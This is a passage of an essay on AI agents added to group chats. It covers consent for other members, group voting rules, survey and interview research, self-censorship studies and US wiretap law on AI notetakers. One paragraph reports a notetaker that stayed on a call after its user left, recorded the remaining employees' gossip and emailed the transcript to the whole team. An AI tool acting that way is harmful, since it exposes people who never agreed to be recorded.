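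Suppose six friends each value the agent's access to old messages at 1 unit, while Chloe values it at −1 and Ben at −8. The total is −3, so the agent gets no access. Without Ben's bid the total would have been +5, so he pays a tax of 5. The method protects him but makes him pay to keep his own illness private. Hu and colleagues make the more practical objection that ordinary users would struggle to understand the tax and choose sensible bids.

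Majority voting is easier to defend when the group needs a single answer. The agent posts in the chat either for everyone or for no one. If six people want it there and Chloe doesn't, someone will be disappointed, and it isn't obviously fairer to disappoint the six. The group can reduce her loss by admitting the agent only for this trip, or by moving its posts to a separate thread that she can ignore.

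Reading old messages is different, because the members don't all need the same answer. If Ben could exclude only his own messages, the majority would have much less reason to override him.

A series of votes can also be unfair as a whole even when each vote is fair. If Ben and Chloe lose every vote about privacy, knowing that each vote followed the rules is little comfort. They could leave, but they would miss the trip, and their earlier messages would remain in the chat.

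### Families and workplaces

The eight friends are roughly equals, so their case makes joint decisions look easier than they often are. An employee who votes against the manager's agent may worry about the next performance review, and a teenager may depend on the parent who set up the family chat.

People who can't refuse openly may protect themselves in harmful ways. Petronio and Child describe a study by Campbell-Salome of young women covered by their parents' health insurance. The women wanted to control their own health information, even if they accepted that their parents, as policyholders, had some right to it. Because they feared their parents would learn about stigmatized services, they delayed care, paid for treatment the insurance would have covered, and deceived their parents. A daughter in a family chat might similarly agree to an agent and then stop mentioning anything important.

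Disclosure can also be one-sided. Petronio and Reierson describe a nursing home where residents had to give up much of their privacy while the staff revealed little about themselves. The residents found this disturbing and often asked the nurses probing questions to make the exchange more equal. An employee can't easily do the same if a manager's agent summarises what employees write and the manager's own discussions take place elsewhere.

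Agents may add a bias towards senior people. In one test, Yang and colleagues gave the most authority to the person with the most junior job title, and told the models that authority depended on who was responsible for the task. Three of the four models did as well as before, but Claude-Sonnet-4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points. The researchers describe the hierarchy in their tests as "a benchmark parameter, not a recommendation", and warn that giving agents a fixed hierarchy could reinforce existing inequalities of power.

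Employers have a legitimate interest in choosing tools such as accounting software without a staff vote, and parents may reasonably make some decisions for young children. But an employer's authority over tools doesn't obviously extend to what colleagues tell one another about an illness. Secret ballots would help when there is a real vote, though not much in a very small team. It would be more dependable to prohibit some uses however the group votes, such as drawing on an employee's health information in a performance review.

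Group rules can also do harm by keeping information in, and a group's authority over its conversation shouldn't prevent a member from getting help. Petronio and Reierson note that people who commit sexual abuse within a family often rely on rules of silence. A teenager in such a family should be able to show the family's messages to a doctor, a helpline or an agent, whatever the family has decided. The same goes for Chloe if she wants advice about a threatening message.

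### The burden of deciding together

If eight people voted on each of 2,000 messages, they would cast 16,000 votes before the agent could start a task such as looking up a flight. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that setting preferences for many photos could become tedious, and their system lets people choose default settings in advance.

Automated negotiation would reduce some of this work. *Privacy Policy Negotiation in Social Media* (Such and Rovatsos, 2014) presents a system that looks for compromises between people with conflicting preferences. The computation grows exponentially, but the system uses shortcuts that gave nearly optimal results quickly enough for a real social network. These shortcuts reduce the computation more than they reduce Ben's work, since the software still has to get his preferences.

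The friends could vote by category instead. They might divide their messages into travel plans, health and everything else, and decide for each category whether the agent may read the messages, keep them and repeat them to others. That makes nine questions, or 72 answers from eight people. This is a lot for a weekend away, but reasonable for a chat that has lasted years, especially if the answers carry over to the next trip and somebody suggests sensible defaults.

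Many groups will never reach a decision. Ana will ask what everyone thinks, three people will reply, and the conversation will move on. The app's default will then matter more than the voting rule. If the app admits the agent until the group objects, it effectively leaves the decision to Ana, but if it keeps old messages closed to the agent until the group opens them, she has a reason to get an answer.

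## What group members know, expect and do

Each of the four views rests on assumptions about the people in the chat. The case for unanimous consent depends on people wanting to be asked, and the case for existing norms depends on members broadly sharing them. A vote is useful only if voters understand what the agent can do. Surveys and field studies can test some of these assumptions, but what most people expect isn't necessarily fair to Ben or Chloe.

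### A survey about bots in group chats

The most direct evidence comes from *Bot Among Us* (Chou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed people about chatbots, or automated accounts, in group chats. Between October 4 and 7, 2024, the researchers recruited 482 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 374 gave valid responses. Each respondent chose a messaging service they used often and had seen chatbots on, then answered questions about it. Of the 374, 244 chose WhatsApp, 83 chose Discord, 40 chose Telegram, and seven chose Viber or LINE.

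The bots they described mostly did simpler jobs than Ana's agent, such as removing spam, welcoming newcomers, sending reminders and playing music. People may object more to an agent that can search 2,000 messages and draw conclusions from them, or they may have become more relaxed about AI since 2024. We can't tell which from the survey, but it is still relevant to friends planning a trip, because 54.6% of respondents had noticed a bot in a private group, which the questionnaire described as typically a small group of friends, colleagues or family.

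Everyone in the sample had already noticed a bot somewhere, so the survey missed people who had shared a group with one without realising it. About 78% of respondents were under 35, and 235 of the 366 who answered the question about technical work experience had some. They probably knew more about bots than most people do, which makes their mistakes more worrying.

### What respondents thought bots could read

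Only 41.7% of participants correctly identified which messages a bot on their chosen service could read. The figure was 58% for Discord users, 45% for Telegram users and 36% for WhatsApp users. On WhatsApp and Discord, the most common mistake was thinking that a bot received only the messages it needed for its job. A bot can keep messages it has already received, but some participants believed that deleting a message would also remove it from the bot.

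Only 51.2% of the WhatsApp users surveyed knew that a bot could see a message sender's username, and about 28% knew that it could see other profile details. One respondent thought that bots could do nothing with personal information because they weren't human, which overlooks the people who run them.

Chou and colleagues found no significant correlation between how much people thought they knew about bots' access and whether they knew which messages bots could read (ρ = −0.058, p = 0.27). So if Ana asks her friends whether they understand what the agent does, she may learn very little from their answers.

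People also don't look for bots very carefully. Fewer than half of respondents always or usually checked for one when they joined a group, and they were no more careful in private groups than in public ones. Some assumed that a bot would greet people or reply to them, so they would likely miss one that only listens. Others relied on the person who had added it. One said, "I trust my friends to choose safe to use bots." That trust supports Ana's authority to some extent, but it also makes her responsible for finding out what her agent does with the messages.

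### What access respondents wanted

Chou and colleagues then asked which messages a bot in a group chat should ideally be able to read.

| Messages the bot should be able to read | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Only those it needs for its normal operation | 41.6% |
| Only those that mention or address it | 31.1% |
| All messages, including any that people later delete | 14.5% |
| All messages, except any that people later delete | 11.0% |
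| No expectations | 1.9% |

Chou and colleagues emphasise that only 14.5% preferred to give a bot full access, but another 11.0% would exclude only deleted messages, so about a quarter accepted broad access. Nearly three-quarters wanted tighter limits.

The most popular answer is less restrictive than it looks, because it doesn't specify who decides what a bot needs. A reminder bot needs few messages, but an agent that summarises the whole chat needs all of them. Some of the 41.6% might therefore let Ana's agent read everything if she asked for a summary, and others might think she shouldn't ask for one.

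Two further scenarios suggest that people do take a bot's job into account. One bot only sent reminders, and the other helped to moderate a group by removing spammers and tracking members' activity. Most respondents wanted each bot to read only what was relevant to its function. The next most popular choice was to limit the reminder bot to messages that tagged it, but to let the moderation bot read everything. In both scenarios, respondents were least comfortable with bots seeing personally identifying details.

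### Concern and stated intentions

Partway through the survey, Chou and colleagues told respondents what bots on their service could access. The share who agreed that bots' access to their data would raise privacy concerns rose from 64.3% before this to 73.2% afterwards, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 27.1% to 37.5%.

Chou and colleagues left Discord users out of these main statistics on concern after noticing an error in the questionnaire. It said that Discord bots could access all messages, but a bot needs Discord's approval to read the content of messages that don't address it. Including the Discord users' answers gives a similar rise, from 60.4% to 68.2%.

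The increase was real but modest, since the median change in people's answers was zero. The survey had no comparison group that answered the question twice without getting the information in between, so some of the increase may have come from people thinking about privacy throughout the survey rather than from what they learned.

In the same survey, 68.4% of respondents, again excluding Discord users, said they would avoid sensitive or controversial topics because of privacy concerns about bots. But the question combined two different reactions, to "stop sharing some sensitive information" and to stop talking about controversial topics. Someone who would only stop posting bank account numbers could agree with it, so the figure doesn't show that two-thirds of respondents would give up difficult conversations.

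Of the same respondents, 42.3% would keep using a bot after learning what it could access. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so at least one respondent in ten planned both to keep using bots and to hold something back.

Their reasons varied. Some found bots useful enough to justify the risk, some already treated anything they wrote to a group as public, and others felt they had no choice. One wrote that anybody who wants to take part in public servers can't opt out of chatbots. If Chloe stays in the chat after Ana's agent arrives, it may be because she feels she has no choice, so Ana would be wrong to conclude that she approves.

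### Six mismatches

Chou and colleagues use contextual integrity to describe six ways in which bots depart from what group members expect.

| Mismatch | What members expect | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A bot receives only messages that address it or concern its task | Some bots receive every message |
| Consent | Members agree before a bot joins | An administrator can add one alone |
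| Retention | A bot uses messages briefly and doesn't keep deleted ones | Its operator may keep them indefinitely |
| Identity | A bot sees the text but not who wrote it | It also receives usernames or other identifiers |
| Tracking | A bot knows a person only within one group | The same identifier can link that person across groups |
| Visibility | Members can see that a bot is present | Some bots look like ordinary members |

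The evidence for these six isn't equally strong. The survey measured people's beliefs about scope directly, but it had no question about whether everyone should have to agree before somebody adds a bot. The expectation of mutual consent therefore rests on what some respondents wrote in their own words. Chou and colleagues may well be right that people expect it, but they can't say how many do, or whether those people want a veto or would be satisfied with a warning.

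When respondents ranked the details that a bot might receive, they preferred giving it their real username to giving it a different pseudonym for each group, even though pseudonyms make tracking harder. Chou and colleagues suspect that people found pseudonyms unfamiliar and didn't see the benefit. That seems plausible, and it means that people don't always choose the option that protects what they care about.

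### Telling everyone and letting them object

Chou and colleagues regard consent in a group chat as collective. They think involving the whole group in each decision would be ideal but is rarely practical, so they recommend that the platform notify all members when somebody adds a bot, explain what it can access, and let them raise concerns or opt out of data collection. This is much like the right to object considered earlier, except that the platform, rather than Ana, would announce the agent.

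Most of their other advice aims to make bots easier to notice and understand. They want clear labels on bots, plain explanations of what bots can read, and a sign next to the text box that shows, before someone sends a message, which bots will receive it. They also say apps should warn people that deleting a message doesn't remove the bot's copy, and could report how many messages a bot has read.

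They base this on five steps that someone has to complete to protect herself: notice the bot, understand what it can access, recognise the risk, decide to act, and then act. Chloe could fail at any of these steps with Ana's agent. Better labels in the chat wouldn't reveal a private assistant on Ana's computer, so Chloe could learn about it only from Ana or her software.

People who feel powerless may read a notice about a bot and carry on as before. Being able to exclude their own messages therefore matters at least as much as the notice.

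### One agent in nine groups

*The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) gives a first-hand account of how friends responded when one of them brought in an agent, which surveys can't show. In February 2026, Leonardo Borges added Liv, an agent he had built using Claude, to existing WhatsApp and Signal chats. Liv was eventually active in nine groups with roughly fifteen to twenty people. Borges and Asif Gill studied exported messages from six of the groups and questionnaire answers from twelve members.

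The groups had no common practice for admitting the agent, Liv. In one, Borges asked each member by name whether they were comfortable with Liv. In others he just introduced it, and one member responded by asking, with an expletive, who Liv was. Friends also created a new group to try to break the agent. One member later said the situation was so unusual that they hadn't known how to approach Liv and had worried about personal information. This member asked Liv for gossip and was reassured when it showed limits.

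These reactions suggest that friends don't already have norms for admitting an agent. They seem to work them out by joking, testing and watching one another, which takes longer than the few minutes the software can need to read the whole chat.

Asking permission didn't solve the problem by itself. One woman agreed to Liv joining the group and later posted a photo of her baby, but nobody had explained that the agent might store what it received in a memory only Borges controlled. Borges and Gill argue that consent to an agent's presence differs from consent to its processing of messages, and that people tend to agree to the agent's presence without knowing about the processing. The woman's own complaint was that Liv hadn't reacted to the photo, which hurt her.

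Her complaint shows that not every bystander wants less attention from an agent. Some of Borges's friends grew fond of Liv, and three of the twelve respondents built agents of their own. A rule excluding agents from all private chats would have disappointed them.

Borges made a similar mistake in his own research. He first asked his friends to consent to a questionnaire, then realised that this didn't clearly cover analysing their messages and asked again. All thirteen people whose messages he used agreed. This doesn't reliably show how often friends would consent, because a friend was asking and the study excluded messages that lacked consent.

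The account has other weaknesses. Borges built the agent, studied his own friends, coded the data alone and sells a product based on Liv, all of which he discloses. The evidence does not include people who had left the groups, who may have disliked the agent most. The study is good evidence that these reactions can happen, but not of how common they are.

### Privacy rules that people break

People who share one account with an AI service face a related problem, because each can open the others' conversations with it. In *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) surveyed 245 such people in South Korea and interviewed 36. Most shared with family, friends or coworkers. Of the 91 statements the researchers coded from participants' descriptions of their sharing rules, 63% concerned privacy, such as not reading other people's chats.

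Yet 30 of the 36 interviewees admitted opening someone else's conversation. Some were curious, and some wanted to learn how other people wrote their requests. One checked how a younger sibling was using the service. Snooping was easy because it often left no trace, and nobody could check whether others were following the rule without opening conversations too.

Many of these rules were only one person's assumptions. Of a husband and wife who shared an account, one said it was fine to look and the other said that even spouses should respect each other's privacy. The eight friends could be just as wrong about each other's expectations of Ana's agent, and they have probably talked about it less than a married couple would.

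People also avoided confronting one another. One account owner pretended not to be bothered by something because raising it could make everyone uncomfortable. The owner also considered changing the password but didn't mention it for fear of an argument. Song and colleagues review earlier research that found people prefer subtle, face-saving sanctions to open confrontation, so some violations go unaddressed. These findings strongly support taking Chloe's situation seriously, because a group can seem to have accepted an agent when its members are only being polite.

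Self-censorship was common too. Interviewees wrote more formally, avoided personal questions, deleted conversations or opened separate free accounts for private matters. One wanted a fortune told but hesitated to enter a birthdate. Being observed made others write more. Some left useful questions for the other users to find, and one polished English exercises in case anyone was reading.

The observers in this study were other people, and the conversations were with an AI instead of with friends, so the results may not carry over to Ana's chat. Some interviewees preferred to share an account with strangers because they felt shyer around people they knew. If Ben feels the same way, he may be less bothered by a distant company reading about his epilepsy than by his manager reading about it, even though the company can keep the information for longer. The researchers recruited participants through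 their own contacts, social media, university communities and referrals, and the findings depend on what people were willing to admit.

Song and colleagues propose different rules for different decisions. The person who pays for an account could suggest its rules, which the others could contest, while people who split the cost could decide by majority. But each author could lock their own conversations, and nobody could open them to the group without that person's consent. Under these rules, the group in the trip example could decide whether the agent posts in the chat, while Ben would control whether it reads his messages.

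### Whether people say less when an AI is listening

Evidence on how people react to being recorded or observed in meetings is mixed. ASAE's *Global Effects of Recording Online Meetings* (2026) notes that some qualitative studies suggest recording a meeting has a chilling effect. But in *Observe, Ask, Intervene* (2025), an AI co-host joined video meetings with its own on-screen tile and announced that it would observe how people talked to one another. Participants reported no negative feelings about its presence, and one hadn't thought about it until it sent a message.

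People who forget that an agent is in the conversation may censor themselves less, but this is a problem for consent because they can't take the agent into account. Fortune's *AI notetakers are creating HR nightmares* (2026) describes meetings in which an AI notetaker stayed on the call after its user had left, recorded the remaining employees' gossip, and emailed the transcript to the whole team.

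People seem more cautious when they expect the AI to judge them. In *Are We On Track?* (2025), an AI tool interrupted meetings to ask whether the discussion was still serving its goals. In interviews, six of 11 participants said they feared that the tool would judge them or call them out for straying off topic, which could make them less confident about sharing ideas. The interviews don't show whether they actually spoke less.

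Doctors have noticed something similar with AI scribes, which listen to an appointment and write the medical notes. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, physicians suspected that some patients reconsidered what to disclose even after agreeing to the recording. One patient with a very sensitive problem didn't want it recorded, even though the doctor promised to delete the recording. The doctor thought the patient didn't want anyone else forming an opinion of him. These are physicians' impressions, but a patient's position is closer to Ben's than that of someone in a business meeting. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* cites early evidence that scribes strengthen the relationship between patient and clinician, partly because the clinician can listen instead of typing.

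Some experiments have found that AI can make people share more. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), members of each group held different pieces of information and had to make a decision together. Groups with an AI facilitator shared 2.9 more facts on average than groups without one, a moderate to large effect (d = 0.61), while a human facilitator made no significant difference. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two randomised experiments with 1,786 and 2,611 participants, who spent ten minutes discussing the use of AI in healthcare. A bot that added missing arguments widened the range of arguments discussed, even when it was labelled as an AI.

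The agents in both experiments did more than listen. A bot that asks good questions may draw out more than its presence suppresses, so the overall result doesn't measure how much people held back. The participants also had little reason to be guarded, since giving an opinion on healthcare technology is much easier than telling friends that you can't afford the hotel they chose.

Claims from companies that sell notetakers need particular care. Read AI's *With AI in Meetings, Women Speak Up 9% More Than Men* (2026) reports that women speak more than men, relative to their numbers, when AI is present. The company analysed 159,870 meetings, according to *When AI is Listening, Women Speak More*, a news article in The Persistent. The article contrasts the result with other studies in which women spoke 25% less than men. Those studies may have covered different kinds of companies and meetings, so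 the difference could have nothing to do with the notetaker.

The effect of a listening AI on what people say therefore varies, probably with the topic, who will see the result, and whether people remember that the AI is there. An agent's presence is unlikely to change a question about flights, but Ben might never have written his original message if an agent had been in the chat.

### Which view the findings favour

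The findings conflict most with the view that Ana's permission covers whatever her agent does. Most respondents to *Bot Among Us* wanted to limit what bots could read, and most misunderstood what bots could already read. Ana can't easily argue that her friends accepted the risk of an agent reading everything by writing to her, since many of them would not have known about that risk.

But people often act as though the inviter's permission were enough. KEYT, a Californian news outlet, describes a July 2026 survey of 500 employed adults in the US, 167 of whom had been in a meeting with an AI notetaker. WorkClaw, a company blog whose figures appear to come from the same survey, reports that 36.5% of the workers who had encountered a notetaker were asked for consent only sometimes, 25.1% said the bot had simply appeared, and 3.6% learned about the recording afterwards. This practice is weak evidence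 of a norm, because nearly 29% of these workers never got a request they could refuse, and others got one only sometimes.

The view that existing norms should decide fits people's stated wishes best. People want an agent's access to match its task and would, for example, give a moderation bot more access than a reminder bot. But evidence from shared accounts suggests that people often don't know which norm the others have in mind, so this view is most useful when the norm is clear.

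No one in the survey had to choose between a veto and a right to object, so support for unanimous consent is weaker than the list of mismatches suggests. The groups that negotiated their own rules provide some support for joint decisions, but people's reluctance to raise complaints is a serious problem for both unanimous consent and joint decisions. Present evidence best supports a limit based on the agent's task, notice to everyone, and a private way for each member to exclude their own messages.

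People's behaviour differs most from their stated wishes when acting on those wishes takes effort or risks an argument. They want limits but don't check for bots, and they agree not to read one another's conversations but read them anyway. Their stated wishes should still be treated as sincere. Chloe does want to avoid the agent, even if she wants to avoid a quarrel more, and a default that protected her without a quarrel would satisfy both wishes.

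### An experiment on self-censorship

A good experiment would use real groups of friends, because strangers have few secrets they would normally tell one another. Each group might have seven members and spend two weeks planning a day out together, with one member volunteering to bring in an agent. Before the agent arrives, the other six would each privately write down one personal fact that matters for the plan and that they would normally tell these friends, such as a health condition or a spending limit. The researchers would then count how many of these facts come up in the chat.

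They would assign each group at random to one of three conditions:

- The group has no agent.
- The group has an agent that receives only messages addressed to it.
- The group has the same agent, but it receives every message and stores them until the study ends.

In both conditions with an agent, the agent would reply only when addressed, and everyone would get an accurate notice of what it could read and keep. Comparing these two conditions would isolate the effect of the agent reading everything. Comparing the mention-only agent with no agent would show whether an agent's presence alone changes what people say.

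The study would need to be fairly large. Suppose 60% of members share their fact when the agent has mention-only access, and 50% do when it reads everything. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 384 bystanders in each condition if everyone acted independently. But friends influence one another, and a modest correlation of 0.1 within groups would raise this to about 576 bystanders, or 97 groups. Three conditions would then need 291 groups and 2,037 people, which is within the range of the online discussion experiments.

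The effect would be far bigger if people behaved as their survey answers suggest. If 68.4% of those who would otherwise have mentioned their fact kept quiet, the share mentioning it would fall from 60% to 19%, and even a small pilot study would probably detect that.

The researchers would also be observing the chat, which could make people cautious in all three conditions. To reduce this, software on the participants' phones could check whether each fact had come up and send back only a yes or no. The researchers should also ask whether anyone had moved to a private side chat, since Ben might tell two friends about his epilepsy there but not mention it in the main conversation.

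Halfway through, each bystander should answer a short quiz about what the agent can read. If people have stopped noticing the agent, normal levels of disclosure would not mean that they are comfortable with it reading their messages. At the end, the researchers could ask the members of each group with an agent, in front of one another, whether they wanted to keep it, and then ask each of them again in private. A large gap between the public and private answers would mean that many people are like Chloe, and that asking in front of everyone is a poor way to find out whether they agree.

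## Whether the law treats the agent as a new listener

In the United States, whether Ana's friends have a legal right to be told about her agent depends largely on rules that legislators wrote for telephone calls. An agent treated like a tape recorder that Ana has switched on adds no new listener. But if the agent's provider counts as a separate party, the provider is a new listener, and some states require everyone in the conversation to agree to that. European law focuses more on who uses personal data and why than on who is listening.

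### One-party and all-party consent

The federal Wiretap Act (18 U.S.C. 2511) prohibits intentionally intercepting calls and electronic messages unless the interceptor is a party to the communication or one party has agreed beforehand. Ana can therefore record a call with her friends, or let someone else record it, without telling them.

She loses this protection if the purpose is to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as invasion of privacy). *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) explains that the wrong must be independent of the interception. Recording Ben to blackmail him would qualify, but recording him to plan a trip would not.

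A federal court often doesn't need to decide whether the provider is a separate listener, because one person's consent is enough and Ana may authorise the provider either way. The issue matters far more in California, where two sections of the Penal Code require everyone's consent.

Section 631 prohibits, among other things, reading a message or learning its contents while it is "in transit" unless all parties consent. Section 632 prohibits using a device to eavesdrop on or record a confidential communication unless all parties consent. The California Supreme Court held in *Flanagan v. Flanagan* (2002) that a conversation is confidential if a party reasonably expects that nobody is overhearing or recording it.

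The two sections treat Ana differently. Under section 631, a participant in a conversation doesn't count as eavesdropping on it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied that principle in favour of a pizza chain in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Papa John's Takes Ninth Circuit Win in 'Session Replay' Lawsuit* (2025). But section 632 also covers participants who secretly record a confidential call, so Ana could break the law by switching the agent on even if a court accepted that it was only her tape recorder.

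Friends often live in different states, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* describes the choice of law for interstate conversations as unclear. California's Supreme Court has applied California's rule to calls that a firm in Georgia recorded with clients in California, so Ana can't safely assume that only her own state's law matters.

### Saved messages and live calls

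In *Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines* (2002), the Ninth Circuit held that interception means acquiring a communication while it is being transmitted. Ana has already received her 2,000 messages, so an agent that searches her saved copies doesn't intercept them. Another federal law, the Stored Communications Act, protects messages held by a communications service from unauthorised access. But it lets a user authorise access to messages intended for that user, and Ben's message was intended for Ana.

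Section 632 probably doesn't help Ben either. People who type in a group chat know that everyone else receives a written copy, so they would have trouble arguing that they expected no record. One court found no expectation of confidentiality in an online chat with Home Depot, although that chat was about purchases, not somebody's illness.

New messages are a harder case because an agent that belongs to the chat may receive each one as it is sent. If everyone can see the agent, its provider can argue that it is an intended recipient. If the agent is hidden, Ben would have to prove that it read his message in transit rather than a moment after delivery.

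Recent rulings on customer-service chats suggest that this would be difficult. In *Gutierrez v. Converse*, the Ninth Circuit ruled in July 2025 that the evidence showed, at most, that a software vendor could read a customer's messages, not that it had accessed them in transit (Mayer Brown, 2025). Judge Jay Bybee argued in a separate opinion that the wiretapping clause of section 631 doesn't apply to internet communications. A Los Angeles judge later dismissed a similar case for lack of evidence that anyone had read the messages in transit (Inside Class Actions, *California Court Dismisses Wiretapping Claims Regarding Retailer's Website Chat Feature*, 2026).

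Judges have also complained about the statute. Inside Class Actions' *California Court Grants Summary Judgment for Defendant* (2025) quotes one who called its language "ill-suited for application to internet communications" and urged the legislature to clarify it. The legislature has since passed SB 690, but according to Duane Morris' *Pixel Tracking Lawsuits Under CIPA Restricted by Passage of California SB 690*, the bill concerns a different provision, which covers devices that record whom someone contacts.

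A live call is much easier to bring within these laws, since an agent that transcribes speech as people talk acquires it during transmission.

| Law | Agent searches Ana's saved messages | Agent transcribes a live call |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Wiretap Act | Probably no interception | Ana's consent is enough, unless the purpose is a crime or tort |
| California section 631 | Probably not in transit | Everyone must consent if the provider is a separate listener |
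| California section 632 | Probably not confidential | Everyone must consent if the call is confidential and the agent records it |

Another California provision, section 632.7, requires consent to record certain mobile and cordless calls even if they aren't confidential. But Daily Journal's *Federal judge limits California call-recording law to traditional phones* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal magistrate judge held that the section doesn't apply when one party uses an internet calling system. If other courts agree, section 632.7 wouldn't protect the friends when they use an internet calling app, although sections 631 and 632 might still apply.

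### A tape recorder or an eavesdropper

Two California cases show why the provider's status matters. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man recorded his own phone conversation and later played the tape for others. The court found no violation of section 631, because people always know that the person they are talking to is listening. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman asked someone to listen secretly to her call with her ex-husband. California's Supreme Court held that the ex-husband had a valid claim against the listener, even though the woman had invited the listener in. The court distinguished repeating a conversation afterwards from relaying it live to an "unannounced second auditor", whether a person or a machine.

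When Ana's agent transcribes a live call, she is like the man with the tape recorder if the provider only supplies a tool, and like the ex-wife if the provider is a listener. Federal judges have disagreed about how to decide which of the two a provider is.

Under the extension test, a provider is an extension of its customer unless it uses the data for its own purposes. The leading example is *Graham v. Noom* (2021). Noom used FullStory's software to replay visitors' keystrokes and mouse clicks on its website. The court compared the software to the tape recorder in *Rogers*, because FullStory stored the data for Noom and nobody alleged that FullStory used the data itself.

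Under the capability test, a provider is a separate listener if it can use the data for its own purposes, whether or not it does. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), a judge applied this test to similar software and gave two reasons. First, Section 631 has a separate clause against using intercepted information, which would add little if someone had to use the information to count as an interceptor. Second, the court in *Ribas* had not asked what the secret listener intended to do with the conversation.

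In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), the judge applied the capability test to AI. Google sold businesses a system that transcribed customer-service calls, suggested replies to staff and sometimes spoke to callers itself. The judge had dismissed the first complaint but let an amended one proceed in February 2025. According to ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025), Google's terms disclosed that it might use call data for its own purposes if the business gave permission, which was enough to suggest that Google was capable of doing so. The judge also accepted that real-time transcription could meet the requirement that a communication be in transit.

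Six months later, Judge Susan Illston of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California agreed in *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, a case about an AI assistant that took phone orders for Domino's. Her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) relied on the company's statements that it used calls to improve its products. ConverseNow argued that nobody has a privacy interest in pizza toppings, but the customer had also given her name, address and credit card number, which Illston found sufficient to allege a confidential communication. Ben's epilepsy, if mentioned in a call among friends, would surely be at least as confidential.

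The two tests would classify Ana's provider differently depending on its design:

| Provider's position | Extension test | Capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Receives nothing, because the agent runs on Ana's device | Extension of Ana | Extension of Ana |
| Processes the conversation but is technically unable to use it for itself | Extension of Ana | Probably an extension of Ana |
| Could use the conversation with Ana's permission, but doesn't | Extension of Ana | Probably a separate listener |
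| Trains its models on the conversation | Separate listener | Separate listener |

The third row is the most important for ordinary products, which may let the user choose whether the company can train on conversations. Under the extension test, Ana's choice of setting could decide whether the company counts as a third party listening to her friends. That seems an odd way to protect people who can't see the setting. The capability test avoids this problem, but it might treat a company as an eavesdropper even if it has never reused the data. It also gives providers a reason to make reuse technically impossible, which would help bystanders more than a promise not to do it.

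Neither test binds every court. Illston mentions a third group of decisions that treats any separate legal entity as a third party, an approach she finds less helpful. The result can also differ under federal law. In January 2026, an Illinois federal judge dismissed a Wiretap Act claim in *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* over an AI phone service used by dental clinics, because the service's maker, RingCentral, fell under an exception for the ordinary course of business. Inside Class Actions reports that the judge considered refining the AI with call data "at minimum incidental" to providing the service. The judges in *Ambriz* and *Taylor*, by contrast, saw the ability to use calls for product improvement as a sign of a separate listener.

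In October 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of claims against Gen Digital, which makes a browser security extension. According to Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Wiretap Claims Based on Party Exception* (2025), the users had not adequately alleged that the company was a third party to their communications with search engines. But these users, like Ana, had chosen to bring in the software themselves. The ruling gives weaker support to a company that reads the words of someone who did not install its software.

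### The suits over AI notetakers

Justin Brewer never had an account with Otter, a company whose AI notetaker joins online meetings and transcribes them. He alleges that another participant's notetaker recorded him anyway. In *Brewer v. Otter.ai* (2025), he accused Otter of violating federal and California wiretapping laws, as well as computer-access and privacy laws. The court later combined the case with other suits as *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation*.

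Otter argued that it only provides a service at the direction of the account holder or host, so it can't be a third-party eavesdropper. This defence is close to the view that the inviter's permission is enough. On August 13, 2026, Judge Eumi Lee allowed the main claims to proceed. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter kept conversations and used them for its own purposes, including developing machine-learning models.

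The federal wiretap claim survived too, although the account holder had consented. The plaintiffs rely on the exception for crimes and torts, and O'Connell reports in *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability* that Lee found their argument plausible. Claims about the capture of voiceprints under an Illinois biometric data law also survived.

Lee dismissed the computer-access claims. She also dismissed the invasion-of-privacy claims of every plaintiff except one who described a call with a medical provider. Calling a conversation "sensitive" without saying what it was about was not enough. Most of the dismissals allow the plaintiffs to amend their complaint.

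A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. The ruling therefore establishes that these claims are legally plausible if those allegations are true. It does not establish that Otter recorded anybody illegally, and Otter can still contest the facts. O'Connell, who advises wealth management firms, goes too far in writing that the court held that such a company can be liable as an eavesdropper.

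The facts alleged in a July 2026 suit against Granola, another notetaker, are closer to the case of a private agent on Ana's computer. According to Bleicher and Landis, the suit alleges that Granola records audio directly from the user's microphone and speakers and advertises that it has no visible bot. Granola can notify other participants, but the user has to turn this on. On some plans, it allegedly uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models unless the customer opts out, which participants without accounts can't do.

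Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies* argues that the federal claim against Granola may fail because the Granola user consented. The California claims would remain, but the named plaintiff lives in Florida, which makes a nationwide class action harder. The firm also notes that, as Granola's privacy policy acknowledges, data can't be extracted from a model after training. If the allegations are true, a participant who finds out later can't fully undo what the user's settings allowed.

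Announcing a recording may not be enough either. In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, a woman who phoned a Chipotle restaurant heard that the call would be recorded. She argues that the announcement didn't disclose that a separate AI company would receive the conversation and use it for its own purposes. This is only an allegation, but it is a reasonable one, because Ana's friends wouldn't learn from "I'm recording this" who will have the recording.

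A provider that also runs the messaging platform may get consent through the platform's terms. A California federal judge dismissed a suit over "voiceprints" on Meta's messaging services because the plaintiff had agreed to the company's use of his data when he signed up, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*. Otter can't use the same argument against Brewer if he had no account.

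O'Connell gives California's damages as $5,000 per violation, so if Ana secretly recorded one confidential call and all seven friends sued successfully, she could owe them $35,000. Otter's terms tell users to make sure they have the necessary permissions, so it is up to Ana to ask her friends.

### Proving that anything happened

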